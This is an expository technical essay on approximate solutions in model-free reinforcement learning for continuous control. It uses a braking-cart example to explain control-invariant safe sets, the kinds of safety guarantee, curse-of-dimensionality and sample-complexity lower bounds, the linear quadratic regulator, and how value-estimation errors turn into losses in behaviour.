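# Approximate solutions in model-free reinforcement learning for continuous control, and what they allow us to guarantee about safety

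## Continuous control tasks and what a safety guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total. Continuous control deals with machines whose states and commands are described by real numbers, such as the joint angles and motor torques of a walking robot. Model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how the machine moves, have produced controllers for legged robots, racing drones and dexterous hands. These methods almost always find only an approximation to the best possible controller, which makes it hard to say what the controller will never do.

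### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state and reward. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a distribution over actions. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the policy the controller, and they minimise costs where computer scientists maximise rewards.

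Running a policy from state s produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, whose discounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total from s under that policy. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it gives early rewards more weight. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates a discount factor of 1 − 1/T with looking ahead about T steps, so with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 looks ahead about two seconds. If the reward includes a penalty for crashing, a crash four seconds away is 40 steps off, so its penalty is multiplied by 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13.

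The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the value of the next state. For a fixed policy, it is V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state, so the current value is the expected sum of this step's reward and the discounted next value. For the best possible policy, the value of taking action a in state s satisfies Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over all next actions a′. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026) states that the control problem is solved once this Q is known for all state-action pairs. The best policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

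The Bellman equation is difficult to solve because it must hold for all pairs of states and actions. If there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can store Q as a table and compute it by dynamic programming, which applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge. If states are real-valued, Q can't be stored as a table, and if actions are real-valued, finding the maximum becomes an optimisation problem at every state. A well-behaved solution may not even exist. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out that without continuity assumptions the optimal value function may not be measurable, in which case the expectation in the Bellman equation is undefined. Most physical models satisfy assumptions that rule this out, but computing the solution is still difficult. The usual approach is function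 approximation, which represents the value function or the policy with a limited number of parameters, now nearly always the weights of a neural network.

### Model-free learning and approximate solutions

A model-based method plans with transition probabilities that it is given or estimates. A model-free method uses only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. A method can be model-free even when its engineers know the dynamics. Most model-free robot controllers learn inside a physics simulator whose equations are fully known, but the learning algorithm uses only the simulator's outputs.

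An exact solution satisfies the Bellman equation for the best policy at every state and action. Model-free continuous control falls short of this for two reasons, both given in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration* (2016). When the dynamics or rewards are unknown, the learner has to estimate Q from samples, and when states or actions are continuous, it also has to approximate the solution. More data helps with the sampling error, but does not by itself fix a network that cannot represent the right function or a training procedure that never finds the right weights.

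### A cart and a wall

Take a cart on a straight track, x metres from a wall and approaching it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s². Full braking from speed v takes v seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the cart travels v²/2 metres before it stops. It can therefore avoid the wall exactly when x is at least v²/2. (Touching the wall at zero speed counts as avoiding it, and a cart that stands still or rolls away is safe at any distance.)

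At 2 m/s the cart needs 2 metres to stop. If it has only 1.5 metres, it will hit the wall one second later at 1 m/s, even with the brakes fully on from that moment. A contact sensor would show nothing unusual until the impact, although the collision is already unavoidable. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation that works through the same example with a general braking limit, calls such conditions inevitable collision states.

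So a list of acceptable states, here x ≥ 0, does not fully define safety. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a meaningful definition must also account for the dynamics, the actuator limits and the control law, for all future time. A control-invariant set does this. It is a set of acceptable states from which some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set forever.

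The cart shows how to check such a claim for the set of states with x ≥ v²/2. When the cart is on the boundary, x = v²/2, with the brakes fully on, the distance x shrinks at rate v. The required distance v²/2 also shrinks at rate v, because the speed falls by 1 m/s every second. The two stay equal until the cart stops at the wall, so the state never leaves the set. The larger set x ≥ v²/4 fails the same check. On its boundary, under full braking, the required distance v²/4 shrinks at only v/2 while the actual distance still shrinks at v, so the cart leaves the set immediately. This set is therefore not control-invariant, even though every state in it is acceptable.

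The states with x ≥ v² form a smaller control-invariant set, and half-strength braking is enough to stay inside it. The largest control-invariant set contains every state from which some controller can keep the system safe, so no controller can guarantee safety from outside it. For the cart, we can find this set with a few lines of algebra. For complex systems it is often hard to compute exactly, as *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) notes of spacecraft-style attitude control. Engineers then use a smaller invariant set and a control law known to work inside it.

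Control invariance guarantees only that a good action exists, not that a particular learned policy takes it. A policy that never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s² is safe only from x ≥ v², and it will hit the wall from many states that a better policy would have survived. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that the region in which a given policy stays safe forever is always contained in the largest region that any policy could keep safe. It illustrates this with an emergency braking task much like the cart, in which a policy trained for 50 steps drove into a state from which violation was inevitable. After 10,000 steps of training, this problem had essentially gone.

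Safety requires more than better optimisation. In the same braking task, Yang and colleagues also ran model predictive control, a method that uses a known model to re-plan a short stretch of the future at every step. With a look-ahead of five steps and no condition on where the plan had to end, the controller followed its objective until it was too late for braking to help. The optimiser had solved the problem it was given, but that problem covered too little of the future.

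The calculation also depends on whether the cart is real or simulated, because computers simulate motion in small time steps, which can change the stopping distance. Suppose the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and, during each step, moves the cart at the speed it had when the step began. From 2 m/s, the simulated cart then needs 2.1 metres to stop. If the simulation instead uses the speed at the end of each step, the cart needs 1.9 metres, and a policy that is safe in that simulator can run a real cart into the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Careful work therefore distinguishes the time-stepped system from the continuous one. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which computes exact values for a system of this kind by dynamic programming, gives the continuous-time safe set only for reference and uses the exact safe set of the time-stepped system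 in its experiment.

### What a guarantee has to name

A usable safety guarantee specifies a property, a horizon, a system or set of systems, and a level of confidence. "This controller is safe" is too vague to prove. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) begins its survey of proof techniques with the specification because somebody has to write down what "as desired" means before a method can check that a system behaves as desired.

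The safety property for the cart is that x never drops below zero. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, this is an "always" property, and a parked cart satisfies it. Reaching a destination is an "eventually" property and must be stated separately.

Whether a state counts as safe can depend on the horizon, which is the length of time the guarantee covers. A cart moving at 5 m/s, 12 metres from a wall, needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting the wall. Under full braking it takes four seconds to get there, so a guarantee that it can avoid a collision for three seconds is still true. Many experiments with learned policies use episodes of about ten seconds, and their results support safety claims only over that period.

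A guarantee may also cover one system or many. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) studies a vehicle approaching a wall at speed v. Its braking strength θ is unknown but lies within a known range, and its stopping distance is v²/(2θ). If a wet floor can reduce the cart's braking to 0.8 m/s², a guarantee that includes wet floors has to require 2.5 metres of stopping distance at 2 m/s. Guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only after training has converged from those that also aim for it during training, when a partly trained policy is already controlling the machine.

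The failure rate and the confidence level in a safety guarantee are different probabilities that are easy to confuse. The failure rate is how often the machine fails, for example a cart hitting the wall in one run out of a thousand. The confidence level limits how often a method that relies on random data would arrive at a false claim. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) involves both. It presents a model-free method from Caltech that can take a limit on the probability of collision per episode as its constraint. Its theorem bounds how far the policy can exceed such a limit at any point in a series of K updates. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the chance of misleading samples at a single update. For 95 percent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ̄ must be 1 in 20,000. Reducing δ̄ raises the confidence but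 does not change the collision limit.

Safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*.

### Four strengths of guarantee

The weakest of the common forms is a limit on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, for instance 1 for each time step in a forbidden region, and requires the expected total per run to stay within a limit. Most constrained reinforcement learning uses this form, largely because a cost has the same mathematical structure as a reward, so existing algorithms can handle it. But the limit constrains only the average, so a limit of 0.1 permits one unsafe step in every tenth run or ten in every hundredth run. Brunke and colleagues place expected-cost limits in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where constraint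 satisfaction is merely "encouraged".

A limit on failure probability requires the chance of any violation during the run to be at most some small δ. This is stricter than applying the same limit to each step. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 500 steps is safe only about 61 percent of the time.

If cost counts unsafe steps, keeping the expected total below δ also keeps the failure probability below δ, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, since it also excludes policies that rarely fail but take many unsafe steps when they do. The argument needs undiscounted costs. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting gave better results in practice, but their formula shows that it weakens the guarantee. For a run of 500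 steps with γ = 0.99, a nominal failure limit of 1 percent guarantees only that the failure probability stays below about 30 percent, because a failure near the end adds very little to the discounted total. A stricter cost threshold repairs this but makes the policy more cautious. They had also tried constraining the failure probability directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because a single "safe" or "unsafe" label for a whole run is such a sparse signal.

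Safety with probability one allows no chance of failure. *Saute RL* (2022) defines a version of the constrained problem in which the cost limit must hold "almost surely", meaning in every run except for a set of runs with total probability zero. Weaker guarantees are rarely enough over long horizons. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each, has about a 50% chance of failing within four hours. But even a probability-one guarantee depends on an assumed distribution of disturbances. If that distribution gives no weight to wet floors, the cart can still hit the wall on a wet floor, even though the guarantee holds. And if the noise has no upper limit, as with the bell curve that many models assume, a large enough push is always possible, so the cart cannot have this guarantee.

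Safety under every allowed disturbance requires the controller to keep the system safe for any sequence of disturbances within a given range, with no assumption about how likely each one is. The usual definition lets the disturbance depend on the action the controller has just taken, because a guarantee that holds in that case also holds when the disturbance depends on less information. Suppose a disturbance can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, this halves the cart's effective braking and doubles its stopping distance to v², so at 2 m/s it needs 4 metres to stop instead of 2. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) computes safe sets for a system with the same limits on control and disturbance, and finds that they shrink in a similar way.

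A worst-case guarantee is the strongest of the four when the allowed range includes everything that can really happen. It reduces performance, since a cart that must always be ready for the worst push has to drive slowly near walls. Designers can make the guarantee easier to meet by choosing a narrow range, so a worst-case guarantee with unrealistic limits may be less useful than an accurate failure probability.

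Mestres and colleagues at Caltech trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, using estimates in the style of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm. On the real robots, the humanoid crawled and squatted within its height limits and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. The team's theorem limits violations to the sum of a sampling error, which shrinks with more trial runs, and the bias of the value and gradient estimates, which more runs do not reduce. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of trial runs or the size of the updates, and they have no tight figure for the bias. The theorem therefore does not cover these policies, and the evidence for their safety comes from the trials. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists as an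 open question whether any guarantee is possible when the dynamics are truly unknown. For most learned controllers in use, engineers know a fair amount about the machine and the policy works well, but nobody knows how far it is from the best policy or in which states. The question for these controllers is what can still be guaranteed when the learner is only approximately right.

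## Why continuous problems are rarely solved exactly

The simplest way to approximate a continuous problem is to divide its state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. Dynamic programming then works as it does for any finite table. The cart has two state variables, position and speed, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10⁴ cells, which a laptop handles easily. At the same resolution, a quadrotor with twelve state variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation) needs 10²⁴ cells. At one byte per cell, the table would fill a trillion one-terabyte drives. A humanoid with 21 joints has 42 joint positions and velocities, which require 10⁸⁴ cells, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

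Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, called this growth the curse of dimensionality. It affects computing time even more than storage. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one sweep through the table takes time roughly proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because each update averages over every possible next state. A sweep is faster if each state leads to only a few others, but the table is just as large. Each sweep also shrinks the remaining error only by the factor γ, so with γ = 0.99, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps.

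### A lower bound for every algorithm

A uniform grid is crude, and a cleverer method might concentrate its effort where the value function changes fastest. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that in the worst case this does not help. They considered problems with n state dimensions and m action dimensions, in which costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a limited rate as the state and action change. An algorithm may query the exact cost and the exact transition probability density at any point, and may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. To compute the optimal value function to within ε at every state, it needs at least on the order of

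(1 / ((1 − γ)² ε))^(2n + m)

queries.

The exponent comes from the transition density, which depends on the current state (n numbers), the next state (n more) and the action (m). Dividing the space of these combinations into cubes of side δ gives (1/δ)^(2n+m) cubes, so an algorithm that makes far fewer queries leaves most of them unexamined. An adversary can then alter the density inside the unexamined cubes by adding or subtracting small pyramids of height δ/2. The altered problem is still Lipschitz and matches the original at every point queried, so the algorithm must return the same value function for both. If the two true value functions differ by more than 2ε, the algorithm is wrong by more than ε on at least one of the problems.

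How small δ must be depends on how much the pyramids can change the value. In Chow and Tsitsiklis's hardest case, every step costs 1 in one region of the state space and nothing in another, and the queries reveal no way from the first to the second. The pyramids can add a route that the queries miss, which the system takes with a probability of order δ at each step. About 1/(1 − γ) steps matter under discounting, and leaving the costly region at any of them saves about 1/(1 − γ) in later costs, so the hidden route changes the value by about δ/(1 − γ)². To detect a change of size ε, an algorithm therefore needs cubes of side about (1 − γ)²ε. If the system mixes, meaning that every state has some minimum chance of moving to a common set of states, the effects of a single transition soon fade and one of the two factors of 1 − γ disappears.

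For a problem with two state dimensions and one action, like the cart, the exponent is 5, so halving the permitted error multiplies the minimum work by 32. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by nearly ten million, unless the system mixes. For a quadrotor, the exponent is 28, and halving the error multiplies the minimum work by about 270 million. Deterministic systems are somewhat easier because a single query can reveal the exact next state, but an algorithm still has to cover the states and actions.

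Requiring accuracy only on average over the state space, rather than at the worst state, does not help either. Chow and Tsitsiklis note that their proofs carry over, because the altered problem has a different value on a sizeable fraction of states. The bound is also nearly tight. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, had already matched it up to a constant factor for mixing problems with one state dimension and finitely many actions. Their algorithm starts on a coarse grid, does a fixed number of sweeps, and passes the result to a grid twice as fine. Each grid takes four times as much computation as the one before, so all the coarse grids together add only about a third to the computation for the last.

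The theorem is about values, but a machine needs only a policy, and a policy can be right even when the values are wrong. As Rawat and Rust point out, adding the same constant to the value of every state leaves the best action unchanged. Chow and Tsitsiklis claimed in their 1989 paper that the same bound applies to finding a near-optimal policy. In *Errata: "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007), they withdrew their argument for that claim but called the claim itself "most likely" true.

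### What a learner pays in data

A model-free learner samples only one random outcome at a time, so the relevant measure of efficiency is the number of trials it needs. Theorists often quantify this with regret, which is the total amount by which the expected returns of the policies used over K training episodes fall short of the best policy's.

The broadest class that they usually study is the Lipschitz MDP, in which nearby states and actions give similar rewards and similar distributions over next states. It includes deterministic systems such as the cart. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can magnify a small difference in state or action, H the number of steps in an episode, and d the number of state and action dimensions together. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, proved that in the worst case regret is at least of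 order

L^(d(H−2)/(d+2)) · K^((d+1)/(d+2)).

Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode. To bring this below ε, the learner needs on the order of L^(d(H−2)) / ε^(d+2) episodes. When L is greater than 1, this number grows exponentially with the episode length H. For d = 3, L = 1.05 and episodes of 100 steps, the numerator alone is about 1.7 million.

The proof starts from a simpler problem, the Lipschitz bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks a point in a d-dimensional box and receives a noisy reward that depends on the point. If the reward function can be very steep, its peak can be very narrow, and the learner has to search the box finely to find it. Maran and colleagues build a steep bandit into an MDP in which no single step magnifies anything by more than a factor of L. The first action becomes the second state. That state and the second action together pick the point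 in the box, and the third state records the reward there, scaled down by a factor of about L^(H−2). Every later step multiplies the state by L, and the learner receives its only reward at the end, when the signal has grown back to full size. The learner therefore faces a bandit whose steepness is exponential in H.

A robot balancing on two legs also magnifies small differences, since a slight tilt grows from step to step, but its controller can correct the tilt. In the hard example, actions after the second have no effect, so the learner cannot use feedback to make corrections. The theorem rules out a guarantee for Lipschitz problems in general, but is less informative about systems that a controller can stabilise.

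Smoother problems need less data. An MDP is smooth of order ν if applying the Bellman equation to a function with ν derivatives, all changing at a limited rate, always produces another such function. Lipschitz MDPs are the case ν = 0. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, gave an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best, from every starting state, using on the order of

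ε^(−(2 + d/(ν+1)))

samples. The algorithm represents Q as a sum of sine and cosine waves. A smoother function needs fewer waves for the same accuracy, about ε^(−d/(ν+1)) of them, and estimating their coefficients from noisy samples contributes the remaining factor of 1/ε². No algorithm can improve on this dependence on ε, because even a one-step problem requires it. The table shows how many times more samples the formula demands when the permitted error shrinks tenfold, assuming one motor for each of the humanoid's joints.

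| System | d | ν = 0 | ν = 3 | Limit of unlimited smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 3 | 10⁵ | about 560 | 100 |
| Quadrotor | 16 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 100 |
| Humanoid | 63 | 10⁶⁵ | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | 100 |

These figures leave out a constant that grows exponentially with both H and d. The algorithm also has to know ν. If its user assumes more smoothness than the system has, the algorithm uses too few waves and the guarantee fails. A foot striking the floor changes a robot's velocity almost instantly, so for a walking machine the safe assumption may be very little smoothness. (Such jumps can also make the training objective itself non-smooth, which causes separate trouble for policy gradients.)

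### Knowing the right features is not enough

Smoothness is a weak assumption, and a stronger one might make the problem easy. One stronger assumption is linear realizability, under which the optimal Q is exactly a weighted sum of d features of the state and action that the learner knows. Only d weights at each step are unknown, and in ordinary regression a number of samples roughly proportional to d would be enough to estimate them.

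Reinforcement learning can take exponentially many samples even when the optimal action values are linear in known features. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, credit the first such result to Weisz and colleagues in 2020, whose proof relied on actions with exponentially small differences in value. Wang and colleagues showed that learning can still be hard when the best action beats the second best by a fixed margin in every state. With d features and episodes of length H, a learner that can only run episodes from the start may need 2^(c·min(d, H)) samples, for some constant c, to come within 0.05 of the best expected return.

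Their example hides one special action among exponentially many. A d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, and each action has one of these as its feature. Before the last step, rewards carry no information about the special action unless the learner happens to pick it. Rewards at the last step do, but each earlier step ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least one half, so the chance of getting that far shrinks exponentially with H. The learner must therefore either guess the special action or reach the last step by luck, and both are very unlikely. Regression does not help, because the learner never sees the optimal Q values it would need to fit.

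This changes if the learner has a generative model, which in learning theory means a simulator that returns a sampled next state and reward for any state and action the learner chooses. In Wang and colleagues' example, the learner can then query the last step directly, where the rewards are an exact weighted sum of the features, and recover the weights from about d queries. The fixed margin makes this work more generally, because once the estimates for the last step are accurate enough to identify the best action in every state, their errors don't carry back to the step before. Without a margin, the exponential lower bound of Weisz and colleagues holds even with a generative model.

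Li (2025), in the thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related case in which the learner chooses from a fixed set of policies that may not include an optimal one. If the learner has a simulator that it can reset to chosen or previously visited states, a single property of the policy set, which Li calls its spanning capacity, determines how many samples it needs in the worst case. If the learner can only run episodes from the start, a small spanning capacity no longer guarantees that a small number of samples is enough.

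When a robot is trained in simulation, the simulator can usually set it to any state, which is not possible with a physical robot. For example, no laboratory can repeatedly place a humanoid halfway through a fall at full speed, although a safety claim may depend on such states.

The exponential examples are also quite artificial. They need an enormous number of actions whose features have almost nothing in common, whereas nearly equal motor torques usually have nearly equal effects. And the exponential growth starts slowly. In Wang and colleagues' construction, d features give about e^(d/288) actions, so hiding the special action among a million others takes about 4,000 features.

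### The linear quadratic regulator

One important family of continuous problems, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), does have an exact solution. Taking action a in state s leads to the next state As + Ba plus random noise, where A and B are fixed matrices. Each step incurs a penalty of sᵀMs + aᵀRa, where the matrices M and R set how heavily to penalize distance from zero and control effort. Engineers use LQR to hold aircraft, satellites and industrial processes close to a chosen operating point.

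The LQR escapes the curse because its optimal value function is always quadratic. The minimum future cost from s is sᵀPs (plus a constant due to the noise), and the unknown matrix P satisfies the Riccati equation

P = M + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The best policy is linear, a = −Gs, with gain G = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Standard software solves the equation for P in a fraction of a second. With twelve state variables, P has 78 distinct entries, whereas the grid needed 10²⁴ cells, and with 42 state variables P has 903.

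In the simplest example, the state s and action a are single numbers, the next state is s + a, and the controller minimizes the sum of s² + a² over all steps. The Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the gain is about 0.618. The best controller therefore removes about 61.8 percent of the deviation at every step, because removing all of it at once would make the a² term too large.

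A model-free method can find the same gain by trial and error. Without noise, a controller with gain g that starts from s = 1 has a total cost of (1 + g²)/(2g − g²) for g between 0 and 2. Outside that range, the deviation never dies away and the cost is infinite. Inside it, the cost curve has a single flat point, at 0.618, and gradient descent with small steps converges there. With more dimensions, the cost function need not be convex, but Fazel, Ge, Kakade and Mesbahi proved in 2018 that gradient descent still converges to the best gain if the first gain already stabilises the system and the starting states vary in every direction. Their result extends to a learner that estimates the gradient only from the costs of simulated runs, and the number of runs it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The condition on the first gain restricts training on hardware, because somebody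 must supply a stabilising controller before learning begins.

Learning an LQR also takes few episodes by the standards of Lipschitz problems. When A and B are unknown, the best algorithms have regret proportional to √K over K episodes, as Maran and colleagues report in their work on smooth MDPs, and the number of dimensions affects only the multiplying factor. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes four times as many episodes, whether the system is a cart or a quadrotor.

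Model-free methods still use more samples than necessary. In 2019, Tu and Recht compared them with model-based methods on the LQR, in the limit of large amounts of data. To estimate the value of a fixed policy, fitting A and B and calculating the value from them can need fewer samples than a standard model-free estimator, by a factor at least as large as the number of state variables. To compare methods for finding a good policy, they studied a simple family of examples on which policy gradient needed more samples than the model-based method by several factors of the state and action dimensions. One likely reason is that each observed transition gives a vector of information about A and B, whereas basic policy gradient reduces a run to its total cost.

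The exact solution requires that states and actions have no hard limits. A linear controller doubles the braking when the distance doubles, but the cart can't brake harder than 1 m/s². The quadratic cost rises smoothly with distance from the target, so it doesn't include a hard limit such as a wall. With hard limits on states or actions, the best policy is generally no longer linear, and the single matrix P no longer describes its value. The one large family of problems that engineers can solve exactly therefore excludes the constraints that define safety for the cart.

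### Real tasks are not worst cases

One objection to these lower bounds is that each describes the hardest problem in a class, and robots aren't designed to be hard to control. The hardest problems let the dynamics vary independently in every unexamined cell of the grid, whereas a few hundred masses, lengths and friction coefficients determine a humanoid's motion through equations that are the same in every cell. The humanoid policies that Mestres and colleagues trained learned to crawl and squat without a grid of 10⁸⁴ cells, so the task must have had some structure that the network and the training procedure could exploit.

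Smoothness is one of several candidates for that structure. Rawat and Rust cite a 1993 result by Andrew Barron, who showed that neural networks can approximate certain sufficiently smooth functions without the number of weights growing exponentially with dimension. They add that finding the best weights may still be subject to the curse of dimensionality, so training may never find a good network even when one exists.

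Randomness in the dynamics may also help. In *Local Linearity*, Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024) studied MDPs in which one application of the Bellman equation turns any bounded function, however jagged, into a smooth one. This happens when noise blurs the next state enough. A simple formula then describes Q well within each small region, and their algorithm's regret grows only polynomially with H. However, for a quadrotor with the smoothness of the table's ν = 3 column, one term of their bound grows as the tenth power of H, and they describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient.

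Perhaps the most important structure is that a competent policy visits very few states. A walking robot repeats much the same cycle of positions and velocities, which traces a thin band through its 42-dimensional state space, and a network that is accurate near that band can control the robot well. Chow and Tsitsiklis's result for average error does not rule this out, because their average gives equal weight to every part of the state space, including the vast regions that no walking robot enters. But the same network can be badly wrong outside the band, and a shove or a patch of ice can put the robot there within a single step.

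## How errors in learned values become errors in behaviour

A network that is accurate only in a thin band of states can control a robot well as long as nothing depends on its estimates elsewhere. But in most model-free methods, the policy chooses actions by comparing estimated values, and training uses the estimate for one state to correct the estimate for another. An error can therefore cause a bad action directly, or spread through training to states where the estimates were good.

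### One round of fitted value iteration

Fitted value iteration is dynamic programming with a fitted function in place of a table of values. Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, describe it as one of a larger family of algorithms. Each round starts with an estimate V of the value function and draws N states at random. In each state, the algorithm tries every action M times in a simulator, notes the reward r and the next state s′, and averages r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. The action with the highest average is the greedy action. The algorithm then takes the greedy action once more and records r + γV(s′) as the Bellman target for that state. With a reward of 1, an estimate of 50 for the next state and γ = 0.99, the target is 50.5. A regression fits a new function to the N pairs of states and targets, and this function becomes V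 in the next round. The resulting policy is to act greedily on the final V.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 tries of each, a round takes 201,000 simulated steps. Fitting Q instead of V takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 targets, because each target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), needs only one recorded transition. Computing this maximum is impractical when actions are real-valued, so most continuous control methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions that score highly under the first network, the critic.

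Suppose the targets are exact and the regression fits them perfectly at every state. If V is wrong by at most D at any state, the new function is wrong by at most γD, because the target multiplies V by γ and taking a maximum cannot increase the largest error. This makes the update a contraction, so each sweep through a table multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

In practice, each round of regression adds some error, because the network and the number of samples are both limited. If the added error is at most ε at every state, the worst error after a round is at most ε plus γ times the previous worst error. Over many rounds, this bound approaches ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the error can accumulate to 10.

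### What an error of 0.1 can cost

Suppose the learned value function V is within ε of the optimal value function V* at every state. The greedy policy scores each action by r + γV(s′) and picks the one with the highest score. Replacing V with V* would change each score by at most γε. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2γε, half because its own score was too high and half because the best action's score was too low. The policy may lose this much at every step, so the discounted sum of the losses is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 19.8.

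A two-state example reaches this limit. It is the smallest case of a construction in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2018). A machine can stay where it is, with a reward of −0.198 per step, or move to a resting state, with a reward of 0 for the move and for every step after it. Moving is better, and the true value of both states is 0. Suppose the estimated value is 0.1 too high for the current state and 0.1 too low for the resting state. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying then scores −0.198 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099, and moving scores 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099. If the machine breaks ties by staying, it faces the same tie at every step and never moves. Its total discounted loss is 0.198/0.01 = 19.8, although each estimate was off by only 0.1.

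If instead ε is the error that each round of fitting adds, V itself can be off by ε/(1 − γ), and the limit on the loss rises to 2γε/(1 − γ)², or 1,980. The same limit applies to approximate policy iteration, which estimates the full value of each policy before improving it, if ε is the largest error in each estimate. Lesner and Scherrer proved that this limit cannot be lowered for any algorithm in the family that Scherrer and colleagues describe. In their example, each round's errors add to the previous round's until the machine chooses a state with a penalty of almost 19.8 per step.

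When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so a bound of 1,980 is uninformative. The error per round would have to be below about 0.005 at every state for the bound to be informative. Lesner and Scherrer showed that cycling through the last 100 policies, instead of using only the latest, reduces the bound from 1,980 to about 31.

A bound of 19.8 could support a safety guarantee. Suppose the cart's only reward is a penalty of 100 for hitting the wall at any speed above zero, with steps of 0.1 seconds. From any state where the cart can still stop, the best possible value is 0. A policy within 19.8 of that value cannot hit the wall within 161 steps, because the discounted penalty would exceed 19.8. At 2 m/s, a cart that can no longer stop in time hits the wall within about 20 steps, so the policy could never let the cart reach that point.

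An error of 0.1 at every state is hard to achieve. At 2 m/s, the true value is 0 when the cart has just enough room to stop and about −82 when it has slightly less. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so they cannot reproduce this jump. Any such network is wrong by at least 41 somewhere near the boundary, where the decision to brake matters most. A penalty that grows with the speed of impact would remove the jump, but the penalty for slow collisions would then be too small for the bound to rule them out.

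### From average error to worst-case error

Regression minimises the average squared error over the sampled states, which does not control the worst error. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 is compatible with an error of 10 throughout a region that contains one sample in 10,000. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) gives this mismatch between average and worst-case error as the reason worst-case bounds have limited use in practice.

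In 2003 and 2007, Rémi Munos derived bounds that use average error instead. These bounds include a concentrability coefficient, C, which measures how far the machine's future states can differ from the training data. In Lesner and Scherrer's version for a standard policy, the loss averaged over starting states is at most 2γCε/(1 − γ)² after many rounds, where ε is now the root-mean-square error per round. C depends on the ratio between the probability density of the states reached by following a sequence of policies for some number of steps and the density of the training data. It is a weighted average, over all numbers of steps, of the largest root-mean-square value that this ratio can have for any sequence of policies.

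If some policy can steer the machine with certainty into a region that holds one in 10,000 training samples, the ratio of the policy's probability of being there to the training data's averages 10,000 in that region. The ratio's root mean square over the training data is then at least 100. Munos's early bounds used the largest ratio. In 2010, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári replaced it with the root mean square and showed that the effect of errors from early rounds fades exponentially, so accuracy matters most near the end of training.

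The coefficient is infinite if a policy can reach a region with no data. It can also be infinite when data are plentiful, if the dynamics bring many states to one place. For example, a braking policy stops every cart that has room to stop, and the states with zero speed form a line with no area. Unless the training distribution puts some weight on that line, the density ratio is infinite. Random disturbances help because they spread out the machine's future states.

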